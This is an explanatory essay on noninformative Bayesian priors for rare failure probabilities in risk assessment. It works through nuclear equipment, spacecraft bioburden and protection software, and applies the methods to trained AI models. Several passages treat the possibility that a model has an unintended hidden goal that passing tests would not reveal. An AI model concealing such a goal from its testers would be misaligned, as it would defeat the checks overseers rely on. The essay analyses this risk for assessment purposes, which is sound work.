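# Representing ignorance about unknown properties of trained AI models in probabilistic risk assessment

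## What a prior for ignorance is, and why trained models call for one

In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts list the ways a system can fail and give each step on the way to failure a probability, along with their uncertainty about it. Some of those probabilities concern things that nobody has measured. A Bayesian analyst must still start from a prior, a distribution over the possible values, which is then updated with evidence to give a posterior. When the analyst knows next to nothing, the prior is supposed to express that, but statisticians have long disagreed about which distribution does so. The choice hardly matters when there is plenty of evidence, but it can change the estimate by a factor of ten when the evidence is a long run of tests in which nothing went wrong, which is often all that developers of AI models have.

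The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first developed PRAs for power plants in the 1970s. Its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) describes the procedure. Analysts choose an outcome to prevent, usually damage to the fuel in the reactor core. They list initiating events, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water, and estimate how often each will happen. An event tree shows how the plant could respond to each event, with a branch wherever a protective system may work or fail. A fault tree breaks each system down into its parts to calculate the chance that the system fails. The analysts then multiply the initiating event's frequency by the probabilities along each path and add up the paths that end in the same outcome. In an invented example, if the pipe breaks once in 100 years and the emergency pump fails on one demand in 1,000, that path contributes one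 accident in 100,000 years. The pump's figure is a probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that a system fails on one randomly chosen use. If the pfd is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the path's frequency. Because the inputs are uncertain, the NRC gives each outcome's frequency as a distribution of values.

### What developers do not know about their own models

A pump's designers chose its parts and can explain what each one is for. The developers of a large AI model did not choose its inner workings. Training adjusts an enormous number of free parameters until the model's outputs fit the data, and the developers get whatever internal structure produces that fit. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want AI developers to adopt the kind of risk modelling used in the nuclear industry. They identify a basic obstacle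 in the developers' lack of a blueprint, worked out from first principles, of the system's internal logic. Interpretability research, which studies how models function, has so far removed little of the uncertainty, and laboratory tests are unlikely to give certainty about a model's behaviour in other environments.

Two sorts of unknown follow from this, and they need different treatment. One is a rate, such as how often the model fails on real inputs, and the other is a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the model has a goal that its developers did not intend.

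Uncertainty about a failure rate involves both chance and ignorance. An analyst who knew a model's probability of failure on demand (pfd) exactly still could not predict whether the next use would fail, because the outcome varies from one use to the next. Her uncertainty about the pfd itself is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge, and more tests will shrink it. Uncertainty about whether a model has a hidden goal is entirely epistemic, because the model either has the goal or does not. If the analyst assigns a probability of 0.1 to the goal, that number describes her knowledge and not how often the goal would turn up in repeated trials on that model.

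Some risk analysts would object to the idea of a prior for ignorance. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, distinguish ignorance from ordinary epistemic uncertainty, using the word only for situations where nobody can meaningfully specify a probability distribution, or even a plausible range. By that definition, a prior for ignorance is a contradiction in terms. The objection is weaker for a rate, which must lie between 0 and 1 and which tests can measure, than for a hidden goal, where the analyst may not even be able to list the possibilities.

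### From prior to posterior

Let $p$ be the pfd. The analyst runs $n$ tests and counts $s$ failures. Each test input must be drawn independently from the operational profile, the probability distribution of inputs the system will meet in actual use. Otherwise, the calculation applies to a different pfd from the one she wants.

For any candidate value of $p$, the probability of that particular run of results is $p^s(1-p)^{n-s}$. Seen as a function of $p$, this is the likelihood. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that its total weight is 1, and the result is the posterior. The sums come out neatly if the prior belongs to the beta family, whose members have a density proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. The exponents simply add. A Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$) prior becomes a Beta($\alpha+s$, $\beta+n-s$) posterior, with mean

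$$\frac{\alpha+s}{\alpha+\beta+n},$$

which is also the probability that the next test will fail.

Brümmer (2011), in *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio*, derives the same formulas for DNA profiles and explains why statisticians call $\alpha$ and $\beta$ pseudo-counts. The formulas add $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the real counts, as if the analyst had pooled her tests with an imaginary database of $\alpha$ failures and $\beta$ successes. A Beta(1, 1) prior therefore amounts to two imaginary tests, one of which failed.

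For a yes-or-no fact, the rule takes another form. The odds in favour of the hypothesis after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. As Brümmer points out for evidence in court, a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. If a model with a hidden goal would pass a test as reliably as a model without one, then a thousand passes leave the prior for the hidden goal unchanged, whereas a thousand clean tests always give some information about a rate.

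### Indifference, and the scale it depends on

The oldest rule for choosing a prior under ignorance is the principle of indifference, also called the principle of insufficient reason. It assigns equal probability to each possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. This works well for a die, but runs into problems when the analyst can reasonably list the possibilities in more than one way.

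*The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (Kass and Wasserman, 1996) repeats an example from the statistician Glenn Shafer about whether there is life in orbit around the star Sirius. If the possibilities are life and no life, and each gets equal probability, the probability of life is 1/2. If they are life, planets without life, and no planets, it is 1/3, although nobody has learned anything about Sirius. Kass and Wasserman do not think this is very serious in practice, because scientists can usually judge what level of detail is sensible. That is less reassuring for a model's hidden goals, because there is little established science to guide the choice. The probability of a hidden goal is 1/2 if the possibilities are a hidden goal and none, but 2/3 if the list separates harmful hidden goals from harmless ones.

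A rate has infinitely many possible values, and there the choice of list becomes a choice of scale. Suppose that one analyst spreads her prior evenly over $p$ from 0 to 1. She has put 90% of it on failure rates above one in ten, and only 0.1% on rates below one in a thousand. Her colleague thinks in powers of ten, as engineers commonly do with small probabilities, and spreads his prior evenly over the logarithm of $p$ between $10^{-5}$ and 1. Each of the five powers of ten gets 20%. He therefore has 20% on rates above one in ten and 40% on rates below one in a thousand. Both would say that they had favoured nothing. A distribution that is flat in $\log p$ has a density proportional to $1/p$ when one writes it in terms of $p$, so it cannot also be flat in $p$. (Bertrand's chord problem, a nineteenth-century puzzle about "random" chords of a circle, turns on the same difficulty.)

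### Four candidates

A noninformative prior is chosen by a formal rule that aims to let the data, rather than the analyst's beliefs, determine the result as far as possible. Four such priors matter for a failure probability, and each is flat on some scale.

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), is flat in $p$ itself. Bayes used it in 1763 and Laplace made it popular. Under this prior, the probability that the next test fails is $(s+1)/(n+2)$, which is Laplace's rule of succession.

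The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), comes from a rule Harold Jeffreys published in 1946. Yang and Berger's *A Catalog of Noninformative Priors* describes the rule as his answer to the uniform prior's dependence on the choice of scale. It makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply data distinguish one value of the unknown from its neighbours. For a single test with two outcomes, the information is $1/[p(1-p)]$, so the prior is proportional to $p^{-1/2}(1-p)^{-1/2}$. The prior rises towards 0 and 1 because test results separate neighbouring values better there. For example, distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 2% takes far fewer tests than distinguishing 50% from 51%. Changing the scale multiplies the information by the square of the stretching factor, so its square root is multiplied by the factor itself, as a probability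 density must be. The rule therefore gives the same belief in $p$, in $\log p$ or on any other scale.

Kass and Wasserman recount a second argument for the Jeffreys prior, due to the statisticians George Box and George Tiao. On the scale where this prior is flat, different data sets give likelihoods of nearly the same shape that differ only in position, so a flat prior treats all outcomes alike. The argument relies on approximating the likelihood by a bell curve, and the approximation is poor in the case that worries a safety analyst, when there are no failures. The likelihood is then highest at the edge, $p=0$, and falls from there.

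The Haldane prior, named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, is the limiting case Beta(0, 0), whose density is proportional to $1/[p(1-p)]$. It is flat in the log-odds, $\log[p/(1-p)]$. Its pseudo-counts are zero, so the posterior mean is the observed proportion of failures. In that respect it adds less to the data than the uniform prior does. *The Counter-intuitive Non-informative Prior for the Bernoulli Family* (Zhu and Lu, 2004) uses this kind of surprising result to teach that neither flatness nor noninformativeness in a prior implies the other.

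The log-uniform prior, which the colleague chose above, is flat in $\log p$. For small $p$, it has almost the same shape as Haldane's prior.

Haldane's prior is constant over the log-odds, which run from minus infinity to plus infinity, so its total weight is infinite. Such a prior is called improper, and it is not a probability distribution. The log-uniform prior is also improper unless the analyst cuts it off at a positive minimum value of $p$. Statisticians still use improper priors because multiplying by the likelihood often makes the total weight finite. Haldane's prior gives a proper posterior only once the tests include at least one failure and one success.

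### From a law of logic to a convention

The four formal rules give four priors, which raises the question of which one represents ignorance. Jeffreys changed his mind about whether such questions have only one right answer. In 1931 he held that a proposition has only one probability on given data, and that anyone who assigns a different one "is simply wrong". By 1955 he allowed that many methods might turn out equally good, and suggested that scientists could then choose among them by international agreement, as they do with units of measurement. He answered "but who needs a definition?" when the statistician Leonard Savage complained that nobody had managed to define "know nothing" precisely.

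Kass and Wasserman, who trace this shift, reflect it in their preferred term, "reference prior," by which they mean a standard of reference. Jeffreys gave up the claim that logic dictates a unique answer, but he still believed in a state of ignorance and looked for the best rule in each problem. He also did not always apply his own general rule. For a probability, he accepted a flat prior between 0 and 1, both when estimating it and when testing a hypothesis about it.

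Conventional priors have practical advantages. Asking experts for their real beliefs takes time and money, and the experts sometimes refuse. Yang and Berger add that elicited priors can be bad because people have systematic biases, and because an interview yields only a few features of a distribution and the analyst fills in the rest for convenience. They recommend running a noninformative analysis alongside the subjective one and tracing the source of any large difference. Subjectivists treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, which needs no further justification, so they have little need for a formula for ignorance. Practitioners have since moved away from a single default prior in several ways. Some fix the prior's mean and otherwise keep it as spread out as they can (constrained noninformative priors), some carry a whole set of priors through the calculation, and some report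 the worst conclusion that a few defensible beliefs allow (conservative Bayesian inference).

Choosing a prior by convention is harmless only where the choice makes little difference to the answer. Kass and Wasserman warn that trusting any default prior is dangerous when the sample is small relative to the number of unknowns.

### A thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 independent inputs from the operational profile and the model handles every one correctly. This seems like a lot of data for a single unknown, $p$. The posteriors are as follows.

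| Prior | Density proportional to | Posterior mean of $p$ | 95% upper bound | Probability that $p$ is below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $1$ | 0.0010 | 0.0030 | 63% |
| Jeffreys | $p^{-1/2}(1-p)^{-1/2}$ | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 84% |
| Haldane | $p^{-1}(1-p)^{-1}$ | none | none | none |
| Log-uniform, cut off at $10^{-5}$ | $p^{-1}$ | 0.00024 | 0.0010 | 95% |
| Log-uniform, cut off at $10^{-8}$ | $p^{-1}$ | 0.00009 | 0.0005 | 98% |

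The formula gives the first two means, 1/1,002 for the uniform prior and 0.5/1,001 for Jeffreys. If the model then handles a million requests a year, the same test record leads to an expected number of failures of about 1,000 under the uniform prior, 500 under the Jeffreys prior, and 245 or 91 under the two log-uniform priors. A regulator who wanted 95% confidence in a pfd below one in a thousand would reject the model under the first two priors and accept it under the log-uniform prior with the lower cut-off, while the higher cut-off would make it a borderline case.

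The uniform prior's upper bound agrees with the Rule of Three, a rule of thumb from outside Bayesian statistics that gives $3/n$ as an approximate 95% upper limit on an event's probability after $n$ trials without the event. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that among the common noninformative priors, only the uniform prior and a less familiar one from the economist Arnold Zellner conform to this rule. That is some reason to prefer the uniform prior where people expect the familiar bound, but it does not make the uniform prior a better representation of ignorance.

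In other respects the uniform prior is pessimistic. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, give the probability that a further $m$ trials all succeed after $n$ successes as $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$. After 1,000 clean tests, the chance of passing another 1,001 is one half, compared with about 0.71 under the Jeffreys prior. The probability that the model never fails is zero, and it stays zero however long testing continues, unless the analyst assigned that hypothesis a positive prior probability before testing, as Haldane proposed in 1932.

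The calculation breaks down with the Haldane prior. After 1000 tests without a failure, the posterior is proportional to $p^{-1}(1-p)^{999}$, and the area under that curve near zero is infinite. One can try to avoid this by using a small positive $\alpha=\beta$ and letting it shrink to zero only at the end, a procedure Brümmer takes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. The posterior mean is then $\alpha/(2\alpha+1000)$, which goes to zero. But the mean also goes to zero after a single test without a failure, and no safety analyst would accept that one success proves a system perfect.

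Cutting off the log-uniform prior makes the posterior respectable and leaves the difficulty in place. For a cut-off $\varepsilon$ well below 1/1,000, the posterior mean is roughly

$$\frac{0.001}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)-7.5}.$$

Each further tenfold reduction in the cut-off $\varepsilon$ adds 2.3 to the denominator, so the mean falls slowly towards zero. The thousand tests can't show whether $\varepsilon$ should be $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-8}$, because a model with either failure rate would almost certainly have passed them all. Kass and Wasserman argue more generally that when an improper prior gives poor results, the problem itself may be hard, and a proper but very spread-out prior is likely to give similarly poor results.

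More testing does not remove the disagreement between priors as long as nothing fails. The uniform prior's mean is about twice the Jeffreys prior's after a thousand clean tests and still about twice after a million, though both means shrink. A fixed cut-off also limits how far the mean can fall. If a log-uniform prior stops at $10^{-5}$, its mean cannot go below $10^{-5}$, which is ten times the uniform prior's mean after a million clean tests, even though the log-uniform prior gave the lower mean after a thousand.

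The priors give closer estimates as failures accumulate. If the model had failed 10 of its 1,000 tests, the uniform prior would give a mean of 0.0110, Jeffreys 0.0105, and both Haldane and the log-uniform prior 0.0100, with no visible effect from the cut-off. The number of failures is therefore a much better guide than the number of tests to whether a sample is large enough for the choice of prior to matter little. For a developer whose model passes every test, the choice can still matter after many tests.

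*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that upper bounds and noninformative priors chosen for safety's sake may backfire when the figures go into further calculations, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". This is a reason not to simply take the most pessimistic row of the table, because a PRA always uses its figures in further calculations. An inflated pfd for one component can divert inspectors and money from another that is more likely to fail.

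## Nuclear plant equipment: the standard noninformative priors

Nuclear engineers have long had to estimate failure rates for equipment that rarely fails, and an AI risk analyst can borrow their methods. The NRC's guide is the *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, by Atwood, LaChance and colleagues (2003). It covers the inputs to a PRA, such as initiating event frequencies and component failure rates, and draws on both a plant's own records and generic data from many plants. The handbook is still in use. Idaho National Laboratory's web page *Other Documents*, last reviewed in May 2024, lists it among the methods behind the laboratory's updates of plant operating data.

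The choice of prior depends on how the equipment fails. A valve may fail to open when it receives a signal, so the analyst counts failures and demands, and the unknown is a probability of failure on demand (pfd). A pump that has to keep running can fail at any moment, so she counts failures and hours, and the unknown is a rate $\lambda$ in failures per hour. In both cases the handbook's noninformative prior is the Jeffreys prior, which it recommends when there is no informed agreement about the likely value or when critics are likely to dispute anything more specific.

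### Counting failures over time

If failures occur independently at a constant rate, the number in $T$ hours follows a Poisson distribution, and the likelihood of $x$ failures is proportional to $\lambda^x e^{-\lambda T}$. The convenient priors here belong to the gamma family, with density proportional to $\lambda^{\alpha-1}e^{-\beta\lambda}$. A gamma($\alpha$, $\beta$) prior becomes a gamma($\alpha+x$, $\beta+T$) posterior, with mean

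$$\frac{\alpha+x}{\beta+T}.$$

So $\alpha$ is a number of imaginary failures, as it was for a pfd, and $\beta$ is a number of imaginary hours.

The Fisher information in a Poisson count is $T/\lambda$, so the Jeffreys prior is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$. This has the gamma form with $\alpha=1/2$ and $\beta=0$, equivalent to half a failure in zero hours. The prior is improper because the area under $\lambda^{-1/2}$ out to arbitrarily high rates is infinite. After any amount of running time, even with no failures, the posterior is proper because the factor $e^{-\lambda T}$ makes the area finite. With no failures in $T$ hours, the posterior mean is $0.5/T$, for example 0.0005 failures per hour after 1,000 hours.

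A prior proportional to $1/\lambda$ looks similar to the Jeffreys prior but, like the Haldane prior, gives no valid posterior after a clean record. Both the Jeffreys and $1/\lambda$ priors put infinite weight on high rates, which a clean record rules out. But the $1/\lambda$ prior also puts infinite weight on rates near zero, and that weight stays infinite however long the clean record is.

Smith's teaching slides for risk analysts, *Bayesian Inference using Python*, give $1/\lambda$ as the Jeffreys prior for an analyst who records times until failure instead of counting failures in a fixed period. The Fisher information is then $n/\lambda^2$ for $n$ recorded times, and its square root is proportional to $1/\lambda$. The Jeffreys prior therefore depends on how the analyst decides when to stop collecting data. In tests of a trained model, for example, testers who plan to run 1,000 prompts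 get the Beta(½, ½) prior. If they instead plan to continue until the first failure, they get a prior proportional to $p^{-1}(1-p)^{-1/2}$ and have no valid posterior until a failure occurs.

Software can hide the problem by substituting a proper prior. Smith's code replaces the $1/\lambda$ prior with gamma(0.001, 0.001). This does no harm in his example, which uses 14 recorded system restoration times from one facility. But with no events in 1,000 hours, the same prior would give a mean of one failure per million hours, 500 times lower than the Jeffreys figure for counts, and that answer would come almost entirely from the arbitrary 0.001.

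### A prior mean of one half

The Jeffreys prior for a pfd always gives a posterior, but the prior's mean is 1/2, and no engineer expects half of all safety valves to fail to open. In *Constrained Noninformative Priors*, written for the NRC nine years before the handbook, Atwood (1994) thought a noninformative prior was ideal for defending a risk assessment against people with competing agendas. But he thought it could be unrealistic, because sparse data leave the posterior mean close to the prior mean, and a PRA combines many such estimates.

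Atwood's example was the high pressure coolant injection system, which stands by to pump water into a reactor vessel when the water level is low. It can fail because it is out for maintenance, because it does not start, because its injection valve stays shut, or because it stops running too early. Operators may also fail to recover it after a failed start or a failed run, which makes six probabilities to estimate. Atwood pooled data from 1987 to 1993, updated a Jeffreys prior for each probability, and combined the results. The system's probability of failure on demand had a mean of 0.058 and a 90% interval from 0.024 to 0.103.

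The customer also wanted to know whether the figure had changed from year to year, so Atwood repeated the calculation with each year's data alone. Every year came out worse than the pooled average because the prior had more influence on the smaller samples. In 1993, the system faced only two unplanned demands and was never out for maintenance, yet the Jeffreys posterior mean for being out is $0.5/3$, or 0.167. The pooled record has one such case in 63 demands, which gives 0.023. The prior inflated the other probabilities for 1993 in the same way, and that year had the highest figure.

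### Fixing the mean and little else

Atwood let the analyst state a mean and otherwise kept the prior as close to ignorance as possible. Cook and Unwin had proposed a similar idea in the 1980s, in *Controlling principles for prior probability assignments in nuclear risk assessment*. They were responding to the criticism that PRAs rely on expert judgments that nobody can inspect and that are more precise than anyone can justify. Under their proposal, analysts would supply only what a simple bounding analysis requires, and a principle of maximum uncertainty would determine the rest of the distribution. They defended this partly by analogy with accounting and with how judges reach decisions.

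The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is high when a distribution is close to flat. Flatness depends on the scale used for the unknown, so one has to choose a scale before maximising entropy. Atwood used the scale on which the unknown is roughly a location parameter, meaning that changing its value shifts the data without changing their spread. For a Poisson rate $\lambda$, that scale is $\sqrt{\lambda}$. The count in $T$ hours has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\lambda T}$, which grows with the rate, but the square root of the count has a standard deviation of about 1/2 at any rate, provided the expected count is not small.

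Call the new scale $\phi$, with $d\phi/d\lambda=\sqrt{J(\lambda)}$, where $J$ is the Fisher information. The Jeffreys prior is flat in $\phi$. Atwood looked for the density $g(\phi)$ that maximises the entropy

$$-\int g(\phi)\log g(\phi)\,d\phi$$

while its total weight stays at 1 and the mean of $\lambda$ stays at a chosen value $\lambda_0$. Adding a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint and setting the derivative with respect to $g$ to zero gives $-\log g-1+a+b\lambda=0$, so $g$ is proportional to $e^{b\lambda}$. To return to the original scale one multiplies by $\sqrt{J(\lambda)}$:

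$$f(\lambda)\propto e^{b\lambda}\sqrt{J(\lambda)}=e^{b\lambda}\lambda^{-1/2}.$$

This is a gamma density with $\alpha=1/2$. Its mean is $\lambda_0$ only if $b=-1/(2\lambda_0)$, so the constrained noninformative prior is gamma(½, $1/(2\lambda_0)$), which is equivalent to observing half a failure in $1/(2\lambda_0)$ hours.

For a pfd, the same steps give a prior proportional to $e^{bp}p^{-1/2}(1-p)^{-1/2}$. This is awkward to use, so Atwood tabulated beta distributions with the same mean and variance. For a mean of 0.001, the matching distribution is about Beta(0.5, 498).

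If an analyst expects a mean rate of 0.001 per hour, her prior is equivalent to observing half a failure in 500 hours. It is still very spread out, with a 90% interval from about 0.000004 to 0.004. After 1,000 hours without a failure, her posterior mean is $0.5/1{,}500$, or 0.00033, compared with 0.0005 under the Jeffreys prior. The same record would give a different posterior mean if she had assumed a different prior mean.

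| Assumed mean rate per hour | Imaginary hours in the prior | Posterior mean after 1,000 clean hours |
|---|---|---|
| None (Jeffreys) | 0 | 0.00050 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.00048 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 0.00033 |
| 0.0001 | 5,000 | 0.00008 |

The analyst can judge how much her assumed mean matters by comparing the imaginary hours with the real ones. If the imaginary hours are relatively few, the Jeffreys prior would have given nearly the same result. If they far outnumber the real hours, the posterior mean is close to the mean she assumed. When no failures have been recorded, the constrained prior always gives a lower estimate than the Jeffreys prior, so a developer who wants a low estimate has a reason to prefer it.

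The choice of scale still affects the result. Maximising entropy on the scale of $\lambda$, with the same mean, gives an exponential distribution, gamma(1, $1/\lambda_0$). With a prior mean of 0.001 and 1,000 hours without a failure, the posterior mean is $1/2{,}000$, or 0.0005. This equals the Jeffreys figure and is 50% larger than the constrained prior's.

Atwood applied his prior to the injection system, using the pooled data to set the mean for each of the six probabilities. For example, operators had never failed to recover from a failed start in five attempts, which gives a mean of 0.083 under the Jeffreys prior. (His text gives 0.0909, but the beta distribution he then uses has a mean of 0.083.) The yearly figures became much more believable. They were now comparable to the pooled 0.058, and 1993 went from the highest mean to one of the lower ones. But Atwood used each year's data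 twice, first to help set the prior mean and again in the update, which accounts for some of the agreement with the pooled figure. He acknowledged that estimating the mean from data adds uncertainty that the prior should include, but he left that refinement aside.

### Data that contradict the assumed mean

The constrained prior works poorly when the assumed mean is badly wrong. Kelly, Youngblood and Vedros (2010) compared it with three alternatives in *Minimally Informative Prior Distributions for PSA*, an Idaho National Laboratory study. (PSA, probabilistic safety assessment, is another name for PRA.) They calculated how the posterior mean rises with the number of failed starts in 50 demands on a motor-driven pump with an assumed pfd of 0.001.

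One alternative is a mixture of two beta distributions, one for a pump in good condition and one for a degraded pump. They gave the degraded state a probability of 1% and a mean pfd of 0.01, ten times the overall mean. They consider the need for the analyst to supply five parameters a serious practical disadvantage. Another alternative, the logistic-normal prior, gives the log-odds of failure a normal distribution, and they matched its mean and 95th percentile to those of the constrained prior. The last, the logistic-Cauchy or "robust" prior, gives the log-odds a Cauchy distribution instead, with tails so heavy that the log-odds have no mean.

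With no failures, the constrained prior gives a posterior mean of about 0.0009, close to its prior mean. The Jeffreys prior gives 0.0098, about ten times higher, which is a large difference for an ordinary test record. The constrained prior is easier to defend here because pumps of this kind do not usually fail once in a hundred starts.

The Jeffreys prior does better if the pump keeps failing. With 25 failures in 50 starts, its posterior mean is 0.5, which matches the observed failure rate. The constrained prior gives a posterior mean of only about 0.05, because it is equivalent to some 500 imaginary starts with half a failure, and 50 real starts cannot outweigh them. The constrained prior's 99.9th percentile is about 0.01, so it assigns almost no probability to a pfd as high as 0.5. It was supposed to add only a mean, but it also adds near certainty that the mean is not wrong by a factor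 of 500.

The alternatives allow the data more influence. With 10 failures, the mixture gives a posterior mean of 0.0575, compared with about 0.019 for the constrained prior and 0.21 for Jeffreys. By then the mixture puts nearly all its weight on the degraded-pump component, and the estimate cannot easily move beyond the range that component describes. The logistic-normal prior gives results similar to the mixture's up to three failures, after which the data outweigh the prior. Under the logistic-Cauchy prior, the data outweigh the prior from two failures on, and the posterior mean then rises about as fast as it does under Jeffreys.

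That responsiveness has a larger drawback than the comparison suggests. Kelly and colleagues say that all their priors except Jeffreys have the same mean, but the logistic-Cauchy prior cannot have that mean with the parameters they give. It puts about 8% of its weight on the pump failing more than half of its starts, so its mean is closer to 0.09 than to 0.001. Fifty starts without a failure remove most of that weight, but if analysts need a figure for the PRA before any tests, this robust prior is almost as unrealistic as the Jeffreys prior it was meant to improve on.

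The constrained prior does not exist in the common case where the analyst records times until failure. The Jeffreys prior is then $1/\lambda$, and the constrained version would be proportional to $\lambda^{-1}e^{b\lambda}$. The area under this function near zero is infinite for every $b$, so there is no mean to fix. Smith recommends the exponential distribution with the required mean instead.

### Spores on a Mars lander

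A NASA project tried several of these priors on real counts. To avoid contaminating Mars, NASA limits landers such as InSight to an average of 300 bacterial spores per square metre. Technicians wipe or swab the hardware, grow whatever they pick up in dishes, and count the colonies. On InSight, 93% of the 2,031 swabs and 63% of the 1,266 wipes produced no colonies. *A Bayesian Approach for Estimating Spacecraft Microbial Bioburden* (Gribok, Seuylemezian and Benardini, 2019) models the colony counts from eight components, which ranged from 0 to 52, as Poisson, with area in place of time. It compares the Jeffreys prior, the constrained prior, the exponential (which it calls maximum entropy) and a uniform prior on the density. It uses the limit of 300 as the mean for the two priors that need one.

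The table gives four of the eight components. The area is the effective area, adjusted for the part of each sample that never reached a dish. The other figures are colonies per square metre.

| Colonies | Effective area (m²) | Jeffreys | Constrained | Exponential | Uniform | NASA's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.616 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.61 | 1.62 | 17.4 |
| 1 | 0.671 | 2.24 | 2.23 | 2.97 | 2.98 | 9.5 |
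| 5 | 1.143 | 4.81 | 4.81 | 5.24 | 5.25 | 11.1 |
| 52 | 0.048 | 1,094 | 1,057 | 1,032 | 1,104 | 658 |

For the cleanest component, fixing the prior's mean made almost no difference, because a prior with a mean of 300 carries only as much weight as half a colony found on 1/600 of a square metre. The choice between adding half an imaginary colony and adding a whole one mattered more, because a whole one doubles the estimate when the real count is zero. When the real count is 52, the estimates from the four priors agree to within 7%.

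Gribok and colleagues then used Bayes factors to compare how well the data supported each prior. A Bayes factor is the probability of the observed data under one prior divided by their probability under another. For the component with no colonies, the Bayes factors in favor of the constrained prior were 12.9 over Jeffreys, 7.1 over the exponential and more than 2,300 over the uniform. For the component with 52 colonies, they were 2.2, 1.2 and 11.8, in the same order. Gribok and colleagues concluded that the constrained prior was the best default for this kind of data.

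The comparison with Jeffreys does not support that conclusion. The Jeffreys prior is improper here, so it does not give the definite probability for the data that a Bayes factor requires. Replacing the zero in the Jeffreys prior's gamma(½, 0) with 0.00001 reproduces both published factors, 12.9 and 2.2. With 0.0000001 instead, the 12.9 becomes 129, although the posterior hardly changes. The comparison with the exponential prior is legitimate, since both priors are proper. But it mostly shows that the assumed mean of 300 was far too high for a clean component, so the prior with more weight near zero did better.

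When the count for a whole group of hardware is zero, NASA's own method replaces it with one. For InSight, this added 2,557 artificial spores, or 1.7% of the total. Gribok and colleagues compare this to a uniform prior, although a uniform prior adds one to every count and NASA adds one only to the zeros. They argue that NASA's methods generally overestimate contamination and may lead to unnecessary cleaning. They may well be right, but NASA's calculation also corrects for spores that the swabs and wipes fail to pick up, and theirs does not. Nobody knows the true density, so the lower figure is not necessarily more accurate.

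### From pumps to trained models

The formulas apply unchanged to a trained model if the tests are independent draws from the operational profile. A pfd usually suits a model better than an hourly failure rate, because the number of failures in an hour depends on how many requests arrive.

Reliability analysts also have a method for uncertain failure counts. Smith describes an inspection report with seven cases of clogged water strainers in 48,180 hours, three of which may not have been complete blockages. The analyst assigns a probability to each possible count from four to seven, calculates a posterior for each, and averages the posteriors using those probabilities as weights. Graders who cannot agree on whether a model's answer was harmful could do the same, but they would need to correct Smith's code for the averaging step. It adds together weighted samples from the four posteriors instead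 of drawing from each posterior in proportion to its weight. The resulting mean of about 0.0001 per hour is right, but the 90% interval, from 0.000055 to 0.00016, is too narrow. The correct interval is roughly 0.00004 to 0.00019.

The mixture prior is also useful when a developer retrains a model, since performance may have changed and Kelly and colleagues warn against letting old data dominate in that case. But the model's degraded state is hard to describe. Engineers have seen worn pumps and know roughly how often they fail, whereas a retrained model may have acquired a fault that no earlier version had.

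A developer's main difficulty is the lack of a population of similar systems from which to take a prior mean. A nuclear analyst can use the industry average for pumps of the same type, which many plants have run for years under similar conditions. A new model has predecessors, but they differ in training and often in use, and there may be no record of the failure in question for any of them. Someone still has to choose the mean, and for rare failures it will outweigh the tests. If a developer assumes a mean pfd of one in a million, the prior has the same weight as half a failure in about 500,000 tests, so 1,000 real tests without a failure lower the estimate by only 0.2%.

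## Protection software that has never failed in testing

A reactor protection system watches the plant's sensors and shuts the reactor down when a reading leaves the safe range. When software makes that decision, the analyst has no industry average like the one for pumps, because protection software often serves a single plant. Software also does not wear out, so if it fails, the cause is a design mistake that was present from the start. A pfd is still meaningful because nobody can predict when the plant will produce an input that triggers the mistake. But regulators usually require a test record with no failures, so the analyst has to estimate the pfd from a count of zero.

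Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that testing alone cannot establish very low failure probabilities, because it would take too long. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, apply this argument to real requirements. For the British version of the European Pressurised Reactor, the claimed pfd of the combined safety systems is $10^{-9}$. By the Rule of Three, 95% confidence in that figure requires three billion demands without a failure, which would take 5,700 years at one a minute. With the Jeffreys prior, it would take about 3,600 years. Flight-critical aircraft systems must fail less than once in a billion hours, which by the Rule of Three requires three billion hours without a failure. By 2013 the Airbus A320 family had flown only about a twentieth of that, in some 80 million flights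 averaging a little under two hours, all after the aircraft had entered service.

Longer testing would not settle the matter either. Zhao and colleagues note that in a very long test, the main doubts become whether the test inputs match real use and whether the testers can recognise a wrong output.

### The chance that software is perfect

Zhao and colleagues consider a different claim, that some software is so simple that its designers may have got it entirely right, in which case its pfd is exactly zero. They call software with a pfd of zero perfect, meaning only that it would never fail in its operating environment, however long it ran. The assessor gives perfection a prior probability $\theta$, as a point mass at zero, and spreads the remaining probability over positive values of the pfd.

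One reason to estimate the probability that software is perfect is that the available evidence fits this claim better than a claim about its failure rate. The computer scientist John Rushby has pointed out that the standard checks on aircraft software are easier to understand as evidence that the code has no faults than as evidence for some tiny failure rate. A 99% probability of perfection is also enough to be 99% sure of no failures over the system's whole life, however many demands it faces. An operator relying on a probability of failure on demand (pfd) instead would need a pfd of about $10^{-4}$ to be 99% sure of no failures in 100 demands, and about $10^{-6}$ for 10,000 demands.

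The figure is also useful for plants with two protection channels, either of which can shut the reactor down. Analysts cannot multiply the two pfds, because an input that defeats one channel may well be difficult for the other. Littlewood and Rushby showed that analysts can instead multiply the pfd of a complex channel by the probability that a very simple channel is imperfect. If the two probabilities are $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$, the pair fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

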